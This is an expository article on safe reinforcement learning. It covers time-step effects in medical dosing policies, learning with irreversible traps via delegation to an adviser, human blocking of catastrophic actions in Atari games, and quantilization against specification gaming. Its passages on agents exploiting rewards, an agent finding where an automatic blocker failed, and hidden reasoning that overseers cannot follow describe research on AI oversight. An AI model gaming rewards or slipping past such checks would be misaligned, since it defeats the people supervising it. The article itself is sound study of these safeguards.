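Binning can also reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose averages 7 from 4:00 to 8:00 but has fallen to 3 by 9:00. A nurse stops the insulin a few minutes later, and glucose averages 3.8 from 8:00 to 12:00. Frost and colleagues pair each action with the readings from the previous bin, which recent research recommends because a reading taken after a dose can't have been the reason for it. In a record binned this way, glucose is normal, the nurse cuts the insulin, and glucose then falls too low. An algorithm that learned from many such records could wrongly conclude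 that cutting insulin causes low glucose, a dangerous mistake when a patient's glucose is falling.

To measure how often this happens, Frost and colleagues used the records of 12,238 patients on continuous insulin from MIMIC-IV, an intensive care database from a hospital in Massachusetts. They looked for high readings followed by an increase in insulin and low readings followed by a reduction. The median response came 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. In more than 70% of these pairs, the reading and the response fell into the same bin, so binning reversed their order. The share was high even for 1-hour bins and grew with bin length. This fits the response times. If bin boundaries fall at random, two events 14 minutes apart share a 1-hour bin with probability 1 − 14/60, or 77%, and a 4-hour bin with probability 94%.

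### A trial on virtual patients

Frost and colleagues then tested whether policies learned from such data do harm. They used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US drug regulator accepts as a substitute for animal tests, with 30 virtual patients: 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for testing. The simulator advances in 10-minute steps, but each dose stayed unchanged for a random time between 10 minutes and 2 hours. A partly trained agent chose the doses in place of a clinician, which produced 10 million steps of data.

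Three algorithms learned from four versions of these records. One kept the original timing, one treated every 10-minute step as a new decision even if the dose had not changed, and the other two used bins of 2 and 4 hours. Behavioural cloning, the simplest algorithm, imitates the recorded doses, while implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are designed to improve on them. Each algorithm was trained 50 times on each version, and the resulting policies then treated each test patient in 30 episodes of up to 48 hours.

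With the original timing, both Q-learning algorithms clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. They did progressively worse with the 10-minute version, 2-hour bins and 4-hour bins. Every algorithm trained on 4-hour bins performed worse than the clinician it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than with the original timing.

The trial had two direct measures of safety: the share of time with glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L, and the share of episodes that ended early because glucose fell below 0.6 or rose above 33.3 mmol/L. Both improved consistently only with the original timing. Nearly all episodes ended early under policies trained by behavioural cloning on binned data. For the two Q-learning algorithms, early endings tended to be most common after training on binned data and least common after training on the 10-minute version.

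The 10-minute version hides no readings, yet its policies did worse than expected even when they could change the dose every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate, because a 2-hour infusion becomes twelve separate decisions, and each could lead to a situation that the records don't cover. Shorter steps also made learning harder for the simulated robots, though for different reasons.

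No policy in the trial had a strict 4-hour schedule, so the results don't show that such a policy must fail. Decisions came every 65 minutes on average in the irregular version of the simulator and every 10 minutes in the regular one. A policy trained on 4-hour bins had therefore learned from distorted data and was tested on an unfamiliar schedule, and the trial's results don't separate the two effects. The test is still relevant because hospital staff don't wait four hours to respond to a low reading. The random timing was less realistic, because a nurse returns sooner to an unstable patient. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over fully to real wards.

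### Testing a policy on old records

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. In the review by Frost and colleagues, 45 of the 50 studies used no other test, and only three included a trial on people.

In the simulated trial, this kind of evaluation failed to notice the harm. Frost and colleagues used *fitted Q-evaluation*, which learns the value of each action under the new policy by making the two sides of this equation agree across the records:

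Q(s, a) = r + γ^δ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward until the next decision, γ is the discount per unit of time, s′ is the next recorded state, and a′ is the action the new policy would take there. The estimates were fairly accurate for the original timing and the 10-minute version. For the binned data, they were 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies' actual results, probably because the evaluation used the same distorted records as the training. If binning makes a harmful dose look helpful, the policy learns to give that dose and the evaluation gives the policy a higher score for it.

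Very short steps can cause a different problem, because each update carries information back by only one step. Information about a death 80 hours later must pass through 80 updates if δ = 1 h and 480 if δ = 10 minutes. *Time After Time* (Wald, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes jumping to the first moment at which the new policy and the recorded treatment differ. In its test, simulated patients received treatment some time after a vital sign fell below a threshold. The average wait was 10 time units in the records, and the task was to predict survival times if it were 2. Fitted Q-evaluation had a normalized error of 0.31, compared with 0.11 for the new method. Even when the wait was 2 in both the records and the new policy, fitted Q-evaluation had about twice the error of the new method.

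A second kind of evaluation, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. A patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of

(probability of the recorded action under the new policy) / (its probability under the clinicians)

More steps mean more factors, so a few patients can end up with nearly all the weight. Suppose the new policy recommends a single action at each step, and clinicians choose that action 90% of the time, independently at each step. Only patients whose treatment matched the policy at every step count. Sun and Tang's test set had about 2,757 patients, and the table shows how many would remain after 80 hours of treatment. The last column gives Sun and Tang's actual *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted patients that would give roughly the same precision.

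| δ | Decisions in 80 h | Patients who agree throughout, in the example | Effective sample size in Sun and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 80 | 0.6 | 48 |
| 2 h | 40 | 41 | 81 |
| 4 h | 20 | 335 | 162 |
| 8 h | 10 | 961 | 306 |

The actual numbers fall more slowly, partly because clinicians often leave a treatment unchanged for hours and partly because Sun and Tang capped the weights and let each policy follow the clinicians' habits 10% of the time. They also accepted a smaller effective sample when choosing policies for the shorter steps. An effective sample of 48 is very small for measuring survival. At the overall death rate of 5.9%, it would include about three deaths, and one more or fewer would change the estimated survival rate by two percentage points.

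### Are shorter steps better for sepsis?

Sun and Tang compared time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, an older version of the same database. They tested each policy on data at each of the four step sizes. To test a 4-hour policy on 1-hour data, for example, they repeated each of its actions four times.

They conclude that policies with 1-hour and 2-hour steps were the best and most stable overall, as long as the algorithm used a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour. On 1-hour data, the estimated survival rate was 95.8% with 1-hour steps, 96.3% with 2-hour steps, 97.6% with 4-hour steps and 93.3% with 8-hour steps, compared with 94.1% for the clinicians. The 4-hour estimate was the highest, but its effective sample size was only 26. On 4-hour data, the estimates for all four policies were between 94.4% and 94.9%.

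This is weak evidence for shorter steps. Of the 16 importance-weighted estimates for these policies, only one has a 95% confidence interval entirely above the clinicians' rate, and its lower end exceeds that rate by 0.03 percentage points. The discount also stayed at 0.99 per step during training, so survival after 80 hours had a weight of 0.45 with 1-hour steps and 0.90 with 8-hour steps. This difference in weight may explain some of the differences between the policies. All the test data were binned, so the estimates could also be too optimistic in the way that Frost and colleagues found for insulin.

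With longer steps, a decision-maker knows less about the state the patient will be in at the next step. When Sun and Tang trained a network to predict each patient's next set of measurements, its mean squared error rose from 0.23 with 1-hour steps to 0.44 with 8-hour steps.

### Choosing when to look again

Researchers can avoid bins by using a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which the time between decisions varies and the discount depends on the elapsed time, as in the equation for fitted Q-evaluation. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) shows how to convert any offline algorithm that learns values to this form, and applies the method to dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. Frost and colleagues used the same framework when they kept the original timing of their data.

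The policy can also choose how long to wait before the next decision. *Timing as an Action* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug and sets the date of the next appointment. An action is a pair (a, k), where a is the treatment and k is the number of time steps the patient continues it. Each appointment has a cost, and the doctor doesn't observe the patient's condition between appointments.

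An algorithm could treat every pair of treatment and interval as a separate action, but it would then need data on each pair. Zhou and colleagues instead use the fact that k steps of a treatment are one step repeated k times. If a patient on a drug stays stable each day with probability 0.9, and a patient who becomes unstable remains so, the probability of being stable after five days is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Data from 5-day intervals can therefore also be used to estimate the daily risk. In a simulated disease with three states, this approach needed 20 samples of each combination of state, treatment and interval to estimate the one-step probabilities to a set accuracy, while treating the pairs separately required more than 100.

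After 200 episodes in a glucose simulator, the method that used this structure scored an average of 42, compared with 33 for the method that ignored it and 27 for one that learned no model of the patient. The uncertainty ranges of all three overlap. The first method most often chose the second-lowest of five insulin doses and kept it for four steps, the longest time allowed. Zhou and colleagues note that this agrees with the clinical intuition that large doses should not continue for long.

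The method doesn't guarantee this, however. The robots with safe action repetition checked their state at every time step and could stop early, while this policy gets no new information about the patient until the interval ends. It balances the cost of an appointment against the expected loss from a long interval, so if that cost is high enough, it may choose a long interval despite considerable risk. A designer who wants a firm limit would have to forbid every pair (a, k) that could take the patient past the point of no return before the next appointment.

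### When one dose is a violation

Whether a single dose can violate safety depends first on what the designer counts as harm. In the sepsis study, a policy earned 100 points only if the patient survived, so a dangerous drop in blood pressure did not reduce the reward if the patient lived. In the insulin trial, 10 minutes at the best glucose level earned about 51 points, and 10 minutes at 2.2 mmol/L, a dangerously low level, lost about 19. Good control at other times could therefore make up for a dangerous low. Even the 10,000-point penalty for an extreme value was less than a policy could earn in 40 hours of perfect control. A state-wise rule, such as keeping glucose above 3.9 mmol/L at all times, does not let good control at other times make up for a low.

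To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the rule applies to a patient whose glucose is 8 mmol/L. The infusion is too strong and lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L per hour, and glucose keeps falling at that rate for half an hour after the infusion stops. If a nurse reviews the dose every hour, one wrong decision is harmless, because glucose is 6 at the first review and falls only to 5 after the infusion stops. A second wrong decision is fatal in the sense used here, because glucose then falls to 3. With reviews every two or four hours, the first wrong decision is already fatal. The delay tolerance is 93 minutes, so a single dose can break the rule if the next review comes later than that.

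An injection is different because staff can't take it back. It is an impulse action, so more frequent reviews don't make the dose smaller, but they do give staff more time to counteract it, for example with intravenous glucose.

Too little insulin usually does harm more slowly. If the patient's glucose stays at 12, the time above the healthy range adds up, and no single hour is decisive. A cumulative constraint, such as at most six hours a day above 10, suits this kind of harm, although a single decision that lasts eight hours could violate it. But a missing treatment can quickly become dangerous if the patient's condition is changing fast. Wald and colleagues give the example of heart failure, in which a patient may be stable for months and then suddenly need rapid treatment.

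Staff in the MIMIC-IV records typically responded to a low reading within about 8 minutes. The full response delay was longer because it also includes the time before anyone took the reading and the time the new dose took to work. A policy that could change the dose only every four hours might add up to four hours to this delay.

### What the records cannot show

Wald and colleagues state two conditions that must hold before old records can show the effect of a new policy. The first, *ignorability*, requires in effect that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If a nurse cuts the insulin because the patient is sweating and nobody records the sweating, the cut will seem to cause the low glucose that follows, even if the timing in the data is perfect. The second, *overlap*, requires that any action the new policy might take also had some chance of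 occurring in the records. If no one ever responded to a low reading within two minutes, the records can't show how many patients such a response would save.

Records also contain only what someone measured. If glucose fell to 3 and recovered between two blood tests, the episode will be missing from the data whatever the value of δ.

These gaps matter most when a policy departs from normal practice. Many of the policies that Sun and Tang trained had higher estimated patient survival than the clinicians' decisions, but they also chose substantially different treatments, and unusual treatments have the fewest patients in the records.

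## An agent that cannot undo its mistakes and can ask an adviser

Hospital records contain no evidence about treatments that nobody gave. An agent could gather that evidence by trying the treatments itself, but one mistake may kill the patient. If the agent can ask an adviser who knows more, it may learn which actions are safe without trying the dangerous ones.

### What makes an action a trap

The car's point of no return was a distance from an obstacle. Many irreversible losses have no such obvious boundary, so Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines them by long-run value. Let V(s, γ) and Q(s, a, γ) be the optimal values V* and Q*, multiplied by 1 − γ so that they stay between 0 and 1 if every reward does. Action a is a trap in state s if

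lim Q(s, a, γ) < lim V(s, γ) as γ → 1

An agent with discount factor γ plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. As γ approaches 1, it plans arbitrarily far ahead, and a loss no longer counts if the agent can eventually make up for it.

One of Kosoy's examples has three actions. "Fall" leads to a state where the agent never gets reward again, "wait" gives no reward for one step, and "earn" gives a reward of 1. The table adds a fourth action, "break", which stops all reward for 1,000 steps while the agent repairs a machine.

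| Action, followed by the best later actions | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | Limit | Trap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Wait | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 1 | No |
| Break | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 | No |
| Fall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The discount factor per step also approaches 1 when a designer shortens the time step and keeps the discount per second fixed. Waiting for one step then reduces the return by less and less, while falling still loses all of it. The humanoid robot example showed the same contrast between ordinary actions and the fatal one.

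### Why trial and error fails

Suppose an agent has two actions, *a* and *b*. In one world, *a* earns a reward of 1 per step and *b* traps the agent in a state with no reward. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The worlds look the same until the agent acts. If the agent chooses *a* as its first action with probability *x*, its long-run value is at most *x* in the world where *a* is safe and 1 − *x* in the other, so in at least one of them it loses at least half of what it could have earned. More experience can't help, because the outcome depends on the first action.

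Kosoy uses this pair of worlds to show that no algorithm can guarantee *sublinear regret*. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy, and it is sublinear if the average loss per step goes to zero as the agent plans further ahead.

The same pair of worlds shows why priors with traps are not learnable in general. A prior is the probability the agent gives to each possible world before it sees anything. If the two worlds are equally likely, every algorithm loses at least half of the achievable value on average, however far ahead it plans. Some priors with traps are learnable, because the agent can first study its environment in a way that is predictably safe. But Kosoy notes that checking whether a given prior has this property is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

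*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and describes how most of learning theory avoids it. Some proofs assume that the agent can recover from any error or that someone resets it from time to time. Others compare the agent only with what it could still have achieved after its earlier mistakes. An agent in Hell performs perfectly by that standard, since all actions there are equally bad. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

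### Handing the decision to an adviser

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or delegate to an adviser at each step. If it delegates, the adviser chooses an action, which has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees what the adviser did and what happened.

The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It gives them equal probability and then proceeds as follows:

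1. It divides time into intervals of equal length. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and adopts the best policy for it.
2. At each step, it checks the planned action against every hypothesis still on the list. If the adviser would never take that action under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. After each step, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
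4. If it deletes the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates if there is none.

The check works because the adviser never takes a trap, so any action the adviser might take under every remaining hypothesis is safe under all of them. In the example with swapped actions, the adviser takes a in one world and b in the other, so neither action passes the check at first. The agent delegates once, sees which action the adviser takes, and acts alone from then on.

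Kosoy calls an adviser *sane* if it never takes a trap and if, in every state, it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above some fixed q. A sane adviser can still perform poorly. Suppose it waits 90% of the time and earns 10% of the time in the three-action example, and the agent knows these habits but not which action is which. The adviser alone gets a tenth of the achievable reward, but the agent delegates until it sees the adviser earn, which takes ten delegations on average, and then earns at every step.

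*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) introduces a weaker condition, *local sanity*. This condition allows for corrupt states, in which the advice or the reward signal is no longer reliable, perhaps because someone has manipulated the adviser. It places no requirements on the adviser in those states. In all other states, the adviser must be sane and must never cause corruption, and at least one near-optimal action must be certain to avoid corruption. According to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the general protection from traps also covers harmful changes that the agent could make to itself.

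For a sane adviser and a γ close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, on the scale from 0 to 1, is at most

C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/q + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here A is the number of actions, t measures how bad a mistake other than a trap can be, and C is a constant. The last factor goes to zero as the agent plans further ahead, so an agent that plans far enough ahead loses almost nothing to traps. The number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so an agent that plans 10,000 times as far ahead makes about ten times as many delegations. Each delegation gives the agent information about which hypothesis is true, and there is only a limited amount to learn.

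The bound is very loose. For the two swapped worlds, even with C = 1, it guarantees a loss below 10% only if the agent plans about 1.3 million steps ahead, although a single delegation solves the problem completely. The bound proves that an agent can learn among traps, but it would be a poor guide to how long a real system needs.

The agent can also still take a trap, because it may delete the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1), and then trust an action that the adviser would never take. Kosoy accepts this risk and lets η shrink as the agent plans further ahead.

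An earlier version of the framework let the adviser make fatal mistakes too, as long as they became rare enough. The probability of an action was at most e^(−β(V − Q)) times that of the adviser's most likely action, where β measures how rational the adviser is. The adviser could therefore often choose actions with small losses, but it had to be extremely reliable at avoiding traps. For example, if the agent plans 1,000 steps ahead and β is 100, waiting can be 90% as likely as earning, while falling has a probability below 10⁻⁴³.

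### A catastrophe that may strike at any moment

Kosoy considers local sanity unrealistic for people, because it assumes an adviser who can already avoid every catastrophe. The problem is worst when the danger comes from outside and strikes at a constant rate, as in Kosoy's example of the possible arrival of a hostile AI. The adviser must then do more than avoid harmful actions, because doing nothing is harmful too.

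Suppose the hazard is 0.01 per hour until someone removes it, and the agent could remove it immediately. If it puts this off for one step, a catastrophe happens first with probability p, and its long-run value falls from 1 to 1 − p. The following figures come from the standard formula for a constant hazard, not from Kosoy's work:

| Time step δ | Probability p of a catastrophe per step | Steps in 100 hours | Probability of a catastrophe in 100 hours |
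|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.00995 | 100 | 63% |
| 1 minute | 0.000167 | 6,000 | 63% |

Under the definition above, any permanent loss makes an action a trap, however small the loss, so each postponement is a trap no matter how short the step is. With shorter steps, there are more violations, and each is smaller. An adviser who thinks about the problem for an afternoon has therefore taken a trap at every step, even though no single step stands out.

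No delay is certain to be harmless, either. A designer who accepts a 5% risk can allow a total delay of 5.1 hours, whatever the agent's time step.

Kosoy's answer, which MIRI lists as *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, divides the world into three kinds of states. In dangerous states a catastrophe is impending, in safe states someone has averted it, and corrupt states are defined as before. The adviser must still be sane in safe states. In dangerous states it may lose long-run value with a small probability p per step, which covers both the outside hazard and the adviser's own errors. It must still take the right next action with probability above q, but it need not be able to take enough right actions in a row.

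Let τ be the mitigation time, the expected number of steps that the best policy needs to get from a dangerous state to a safe one. If catastrophes come much sooner than the end of the planning horizon, and mitigation takes much less time than that horizon, the regret is at most of the order of

p × τ^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(−3/4)

This guarantee is useful only for rare hazards. With hourly steps, p = 0.00995 and τ = 1, the limit on regret for an agent that plans 1,000 hours ahead is 1.8 if the hidden constant is 1. Regret can't exceed 1, so that limit guarantees nothing.

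The time step cancels out of the formula. If the agent decides every minute instead of every hour, p becomes about 60 times smaller, while τ and the planning horizon contain 60 times as many steps. The factors 1/60, 60^(1/4) and 60^(3/4) multiply to 1, so the guarantee stays the same if the other constants, such as the adviser's chance q of a right action at each step, don't change.

Kosoy gives an example in which the agent does far better than its adviser. To end the danger, someone must enter a secret string of n binary digits. Each step adds a digit or deletes the last one, and carries a probability p of catastrophe. Confirming a complete string ends the danger if the string is right and causes a catastrophe if it is wrong. The adviser is much better at recognising the right string than at finding it. It adds and deletes digits at random until the string is complete. It then confirms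 the right string with probability q and a wrong one only with probability p, and otherwise deletes a digit.

The agent has a fixed list of N candidate strings. It can enter one of them itself and delegate the last decision. Kosoy lets the string get longer while p shrinks as n⁻⁵ and 1 − γ as n⁻⁶, and obtains these probabilities of a catastrophe:

| Who acts | Probability of a catastrophe for large n |
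|---|---|
| The best policy, which knows the string | At most of order n⁻⁴ |
| The agent with its adviser | At most of order n^(−1/4) |
| The adviser alone | Approaches 1 |

With all constants set to 1 and n = 30, the adviser alone would need about a billion steps, each with a 1 in 24 million chance of a catastrophe, so it would almost certainly cause one. The agent's chance of a catastrophe is at most 43% at the same n, and this bound falls to 10% only at n = 10,000. The example proves that an agent can avert a catastrophe that its adviser can't, but the guarantee improves very slowly as n grows.

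### Extending a set of safe actions

An agent can sometimes learn safely without an adviser. In a proposal that Kosoy calls an *expanding safety envelope*, each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if it is true, including an optimal one for every state. The agent begins with the actions that are safe under all hypotheses and chooses among them at random. Its observations rule out some hypotheses, which may make more actions certain to be safe. The agent repeats this until it either knows enough safe actions for an optimal policy or can't extend the set.

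No action is safe in both of the swapped worlds, so this agent couldn't start. If it could first read a sign showing which action was the trap, it would do so and then act. Kosoy argues that a program can efficiently check whether the method will succeed for a given list of hypotheses, whereas deciding learnability in general is NP-hard.

Kosoy also suggests applying the method to *quasi-traps*, mistakes that lose a lot of reward but can be reversed, such as the broken machine in the table. For an agent that plans 100 steps ahead, 1,000 steps without reward are almost as bad as a trap. Most known regret bounds depend on the worst mistake of this kind, even if the agent could easily have avoided it. An agent that explored cautiously only where mistakes would lose a lot of reward might learn from much less data. This is still a conjecture, and Kosoy gives no regret bound for it.

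### Blocking single actions in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a more direct form of help. A person watched an agent learn to play Atari games and checked every action before it took effect. If an action would have been catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours.

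The researchers defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. Both agents learned to play well without causing a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the agent must not die on the first level, and blocking reduced deaths from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

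For comparison, some agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked their actions. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight but never stopped completely. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting how bad the forbidden zone was and had to enter it again to relearn this. A penalty also can't prevent the first catastrophe, so penalties are not enough when a catastrophe can't be undone.

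All three catastrophes were "locally avoidable", meaning that a different action just beforehand would have prevented them. The person had to recognise an imminent catastrophe but needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier. Someone who judged each action only by its immediate result would intervene too late, as would a car's safety filter that predicted only a short time ahead.

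The person also needs time to react, so the researchers slowed the games during the first phase. They conclude that the scheme can't work for inherently fast tasks, and estimate that some other Atari games would need years of human attention. In Pong, the automatic blocker stopped even an agent that had learned to seek out catastrophes, but in Road Runner the agent found situations in which the blocker failed.

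### A catastrophe without a dangerous action

Blocking assumes that some action is dangerous enough to notice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, construct a case in which no single action is. Let μₜ be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at step t if none has happened before. The agent survives T steps with probability

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

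Each situation in the construction is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses between two actions. The range is divided into f equal sections. In each section, one action has no risk, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to at most 1/(2f) in the middle. Which action is safe varies between sections without any pattern, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking the adviser about one.

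Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the agent can ask 1,000 questions. It learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and guesses wrong about half of the time in the others. No action has a risk above 0.005%, and a wrong one has a risk of 0.0025% on average. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000. The adviser knows the safe action everywhere and is certain to survive.

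Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this happens to every algorithm if the share of steps on which it asks for advice goes to zero. A filter that checked for noticeably risky actions would never intervene, as with the walker's evenly spread risk.

They also prove that asking can work under two assumptions. The adviser's policy must belong to a class that a program could learn if there were no catastrophes. And an action that the adviser takes in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one:

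|μ(s, adviser's action in s) − μ(s, adviser's action in s′)| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

A driver can satisfy this assumption by leaving some room, but braking at the last possible moment violates it, because an action that was right one centimetre earlier is now fatal.

The algorithm learns to predict the adviser's actions from the adviser's answers. Before it acts on a prediction, it looks for an earlier, similar situation in which the adviser chose the predicted action. If it finds none, it asks the adviser. Learning keeps the number of mistakes small, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the damage from each. Together they bring the total extra risk, not just the average per step, to zero as T grows.

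The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible changes. The limit on how many questions its algorithm asks grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, this allows questions on 3% of a million steps if n = 1, but on 53% if n = 10. Real situations usually need many more dimensions, so the agent may take impractically long to become self-sufficient.

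Shorter time steps increase the burden on the adviser. With n = 1, if the agent makes ten times as many decisions per hour, the limit on questions per hour rises by a factor of 5.6, and the adviser has less time to answer each one.

Kosoy's agent can outperform a mediocre adviser, but it needs one that never falls into a trap, and the proof covers only finitely many states and hypotheses. The agent in the later paper by Plaut and colleagues can handle infinitely many states, but it is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the adviser, so the guarantee is worthless if the adviser is unsafe.

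### How often can an imitator make a mistake?

The idealized agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also learns from a mentor. It avoids causing any unprecedented event of a chosen class, with a probability as high as the designer wants, even though nobody has told it which events are bad. It still does at least as well as the mentor. Because the guarantee concerns events, it should apply whether one action or a thousand cause the event. The guarantee does not cover disasters that have happened before. The agent is also practical to compute only if it considers very simple models of the world.

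An agent that copies its adviser has no such protection, and shorter steps can make it more dangerous. Suppose a copying error leads it to take a fatal action in one decision in a million. Over 100 hours, it has a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe if it decides once an hour and a 30% chance if it decides once a second. The risk grows because the error rate is fixed per decision. The outside hazard's rate was fixed per hour, so its total risk was the same for every step size.

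The calculation applies to impulse actions. If a mistake becomes fatal only after several minutes of repetition, and the agent's errors are independent, shorter steps make the agent safer, as they did for the car. The safest time step for an imitator therefore depends on whether one brief action can cause the harm.

### Plans the adviser does not understand

All of these methods assume that the adviser's judgement remains good while the agent acts, but a person who acts sensibly on their own can be a poor adviser partway through someone else's plan. A critic of Kosoy's proposal objected that the agent may change the world in ways the adviser can't follow. Suppose the agent starts building a nuclear reactor and then delegates a decision about a valve. An adviser who would never have built a reactor may not know which setting is safe.

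Kosoy accepts that the problem is real and attributes it to hidden reasoning. A person's next action depends on their thoughts as well as on the visible situation. If the agent acts as the adviser would have acted, those thoughts remain inside the agent, so the adviser can't continue from where the agent stopped.

The proposed remedy is for the adviser to keep a diary of the reasons for each action. The agent learns to keep one too, because it may only act as the adviser might have acted. If the adviser wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, the agent isn't allowed to either.

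The critic replied that this amounts to requiring transparency, the ability to see why the agent acts as it does. Kosoy agreed that one could describe it that way, but argued that ordinary delegation would make the agent transparent without a separate technique. The reply seems promising for plans that people can explain to one another. But Kosoy presented it as an idea that still needed formal analysis, and it works only if the entries are accurate and the adviser can understand them in time. A reactor plan may take thousands of steps, and an adviser might have taken each one for some other reason, so an adviser who checks one step at a time could approve them all.

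## An assistant checked one step at a time

An automatic check on each step can miss a dangerous plan, just as an adviser can. How badly it fails depends on the standard the designer uses. The designer might compare each step with what a trusted person might have done, compare it with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, or judge it by how useful an overseer expects it to be.

### Choosing among a person's better options

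Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization* in 2015 for agents whose stated goal leaves out something their operators care about. In MIRI's example, an agent meant to make money on the stock market accidentally causes a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes. A quantilizer starts with the actions a trusted person might take and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction φ of the probability, and picks one of them at random, weighted by probability.

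With φ = 0.1, the agent discards nine tenths of the person's probability and multiplies the rest by ten. If the person would cause some harm with probability ε, the agent therefore causes it with probability at most ε/φ. If the person takes a harmful action once in a thousand times, the agent takes it at most once in a hundred, even if it has the highest expected utility and a maximizer would always choose it. The agent's expected cost is likewise at most 1/φ times the person's, which is 10 times for φ = 0.1 and 100 times for φ = 0.01.

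This limit applies to a single decision. Suppose the owner of a small company reviews ten supply contracts one at a time, and is equally likely to renew each one or move it to a cheap new supplier. Neither choice is harmful by itself, but if all ten contracts move, the company will go bankrupt as soon as the new supplier fails. The owner would move all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024. An assistant that quantilizes each decision with φ = 0.5 ranks the cheap supplier first, keeps the half of the owner's choices that it ranks higher, and so moves every contract. It is certain to put the company at risk, even though the owner would make each of its individual choices half of the time.

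Over N separate decisions, the probability of an outcome can grow by a factor of up to (1/φ)^N, which is 1,024 for φ = 0.5 and N = 10. The factor doesn't compound if a single action does the harm and the risk doesn't depend on earlier decisions. If the owner pays a fraudulent invoice in 0.1% of her decisions, her risk over ten decisions is 1.0%, and the assistant's is at most 2.0%. Quantilizing each step therefore protects well against single harmful actions but very little against harmful combinations of actions.

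The time step matters too, because the factor applies to each decision. An assistant that decides once an hour with φ = 0.5 can at most double the probability of any outcome during that hour. An assistant that decides once a minute needs φ = 0.5^(1/60), or about 0.989, to keep the same hourly limit, and one that decides once a second needs about 0.9998. These figures are calculated from Taylor's limit and are not published results.

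With φ = 0.989, the assistant rejects only the worst 1.1% of what the owner might do in each minute, so it can hardly improve on her. Suppose the benefits of each minute's decision are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An assistant that picks from the better half of all possible hour-long plans gains 6.2 over the owner on average. One that rejects the worst 1.1% in each minute gains only 1.8, although both can at most double the probability of any harm.

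### Quantilizing a whole plan

Quantilizing the whole plan is therefore better where possible. With ten contracts and φ = 0.5, an assistant that chooses among the better half of all ten-contract plans has at most a 0.2% chance of moving all ten. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) takes this approach, treating an agent's entire policy as one action when a task has many steps.

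Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real aim:

| Task | Real aim | Stated reward | How a maximizer exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car between two hills | Reach the finish quickly | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| One-legged robot | Hop forward without falling | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Pinball | Score without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

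The quantilizers imitated the fraction φ of human runs with the highest stated reward. They did better than the maximizers on the real aim in all three tasks. In the hopping robot task, the quantilizer with φ = 0.01 also did much better than an agent that imitated all the runs, but larger values of φ made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that agent.

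Lack of data may explain part of this. When a whole run counts as one action, it is only one example, so the best 1% of the runs gives about 38 examples for the hopping robot and 4 for pinball. The agents also learned to copy these runs one decision at a time, and their copying errors could take them outside Taylor's limit. Carey acknowledges that a trained quantilizer only approximates the one in the theory.

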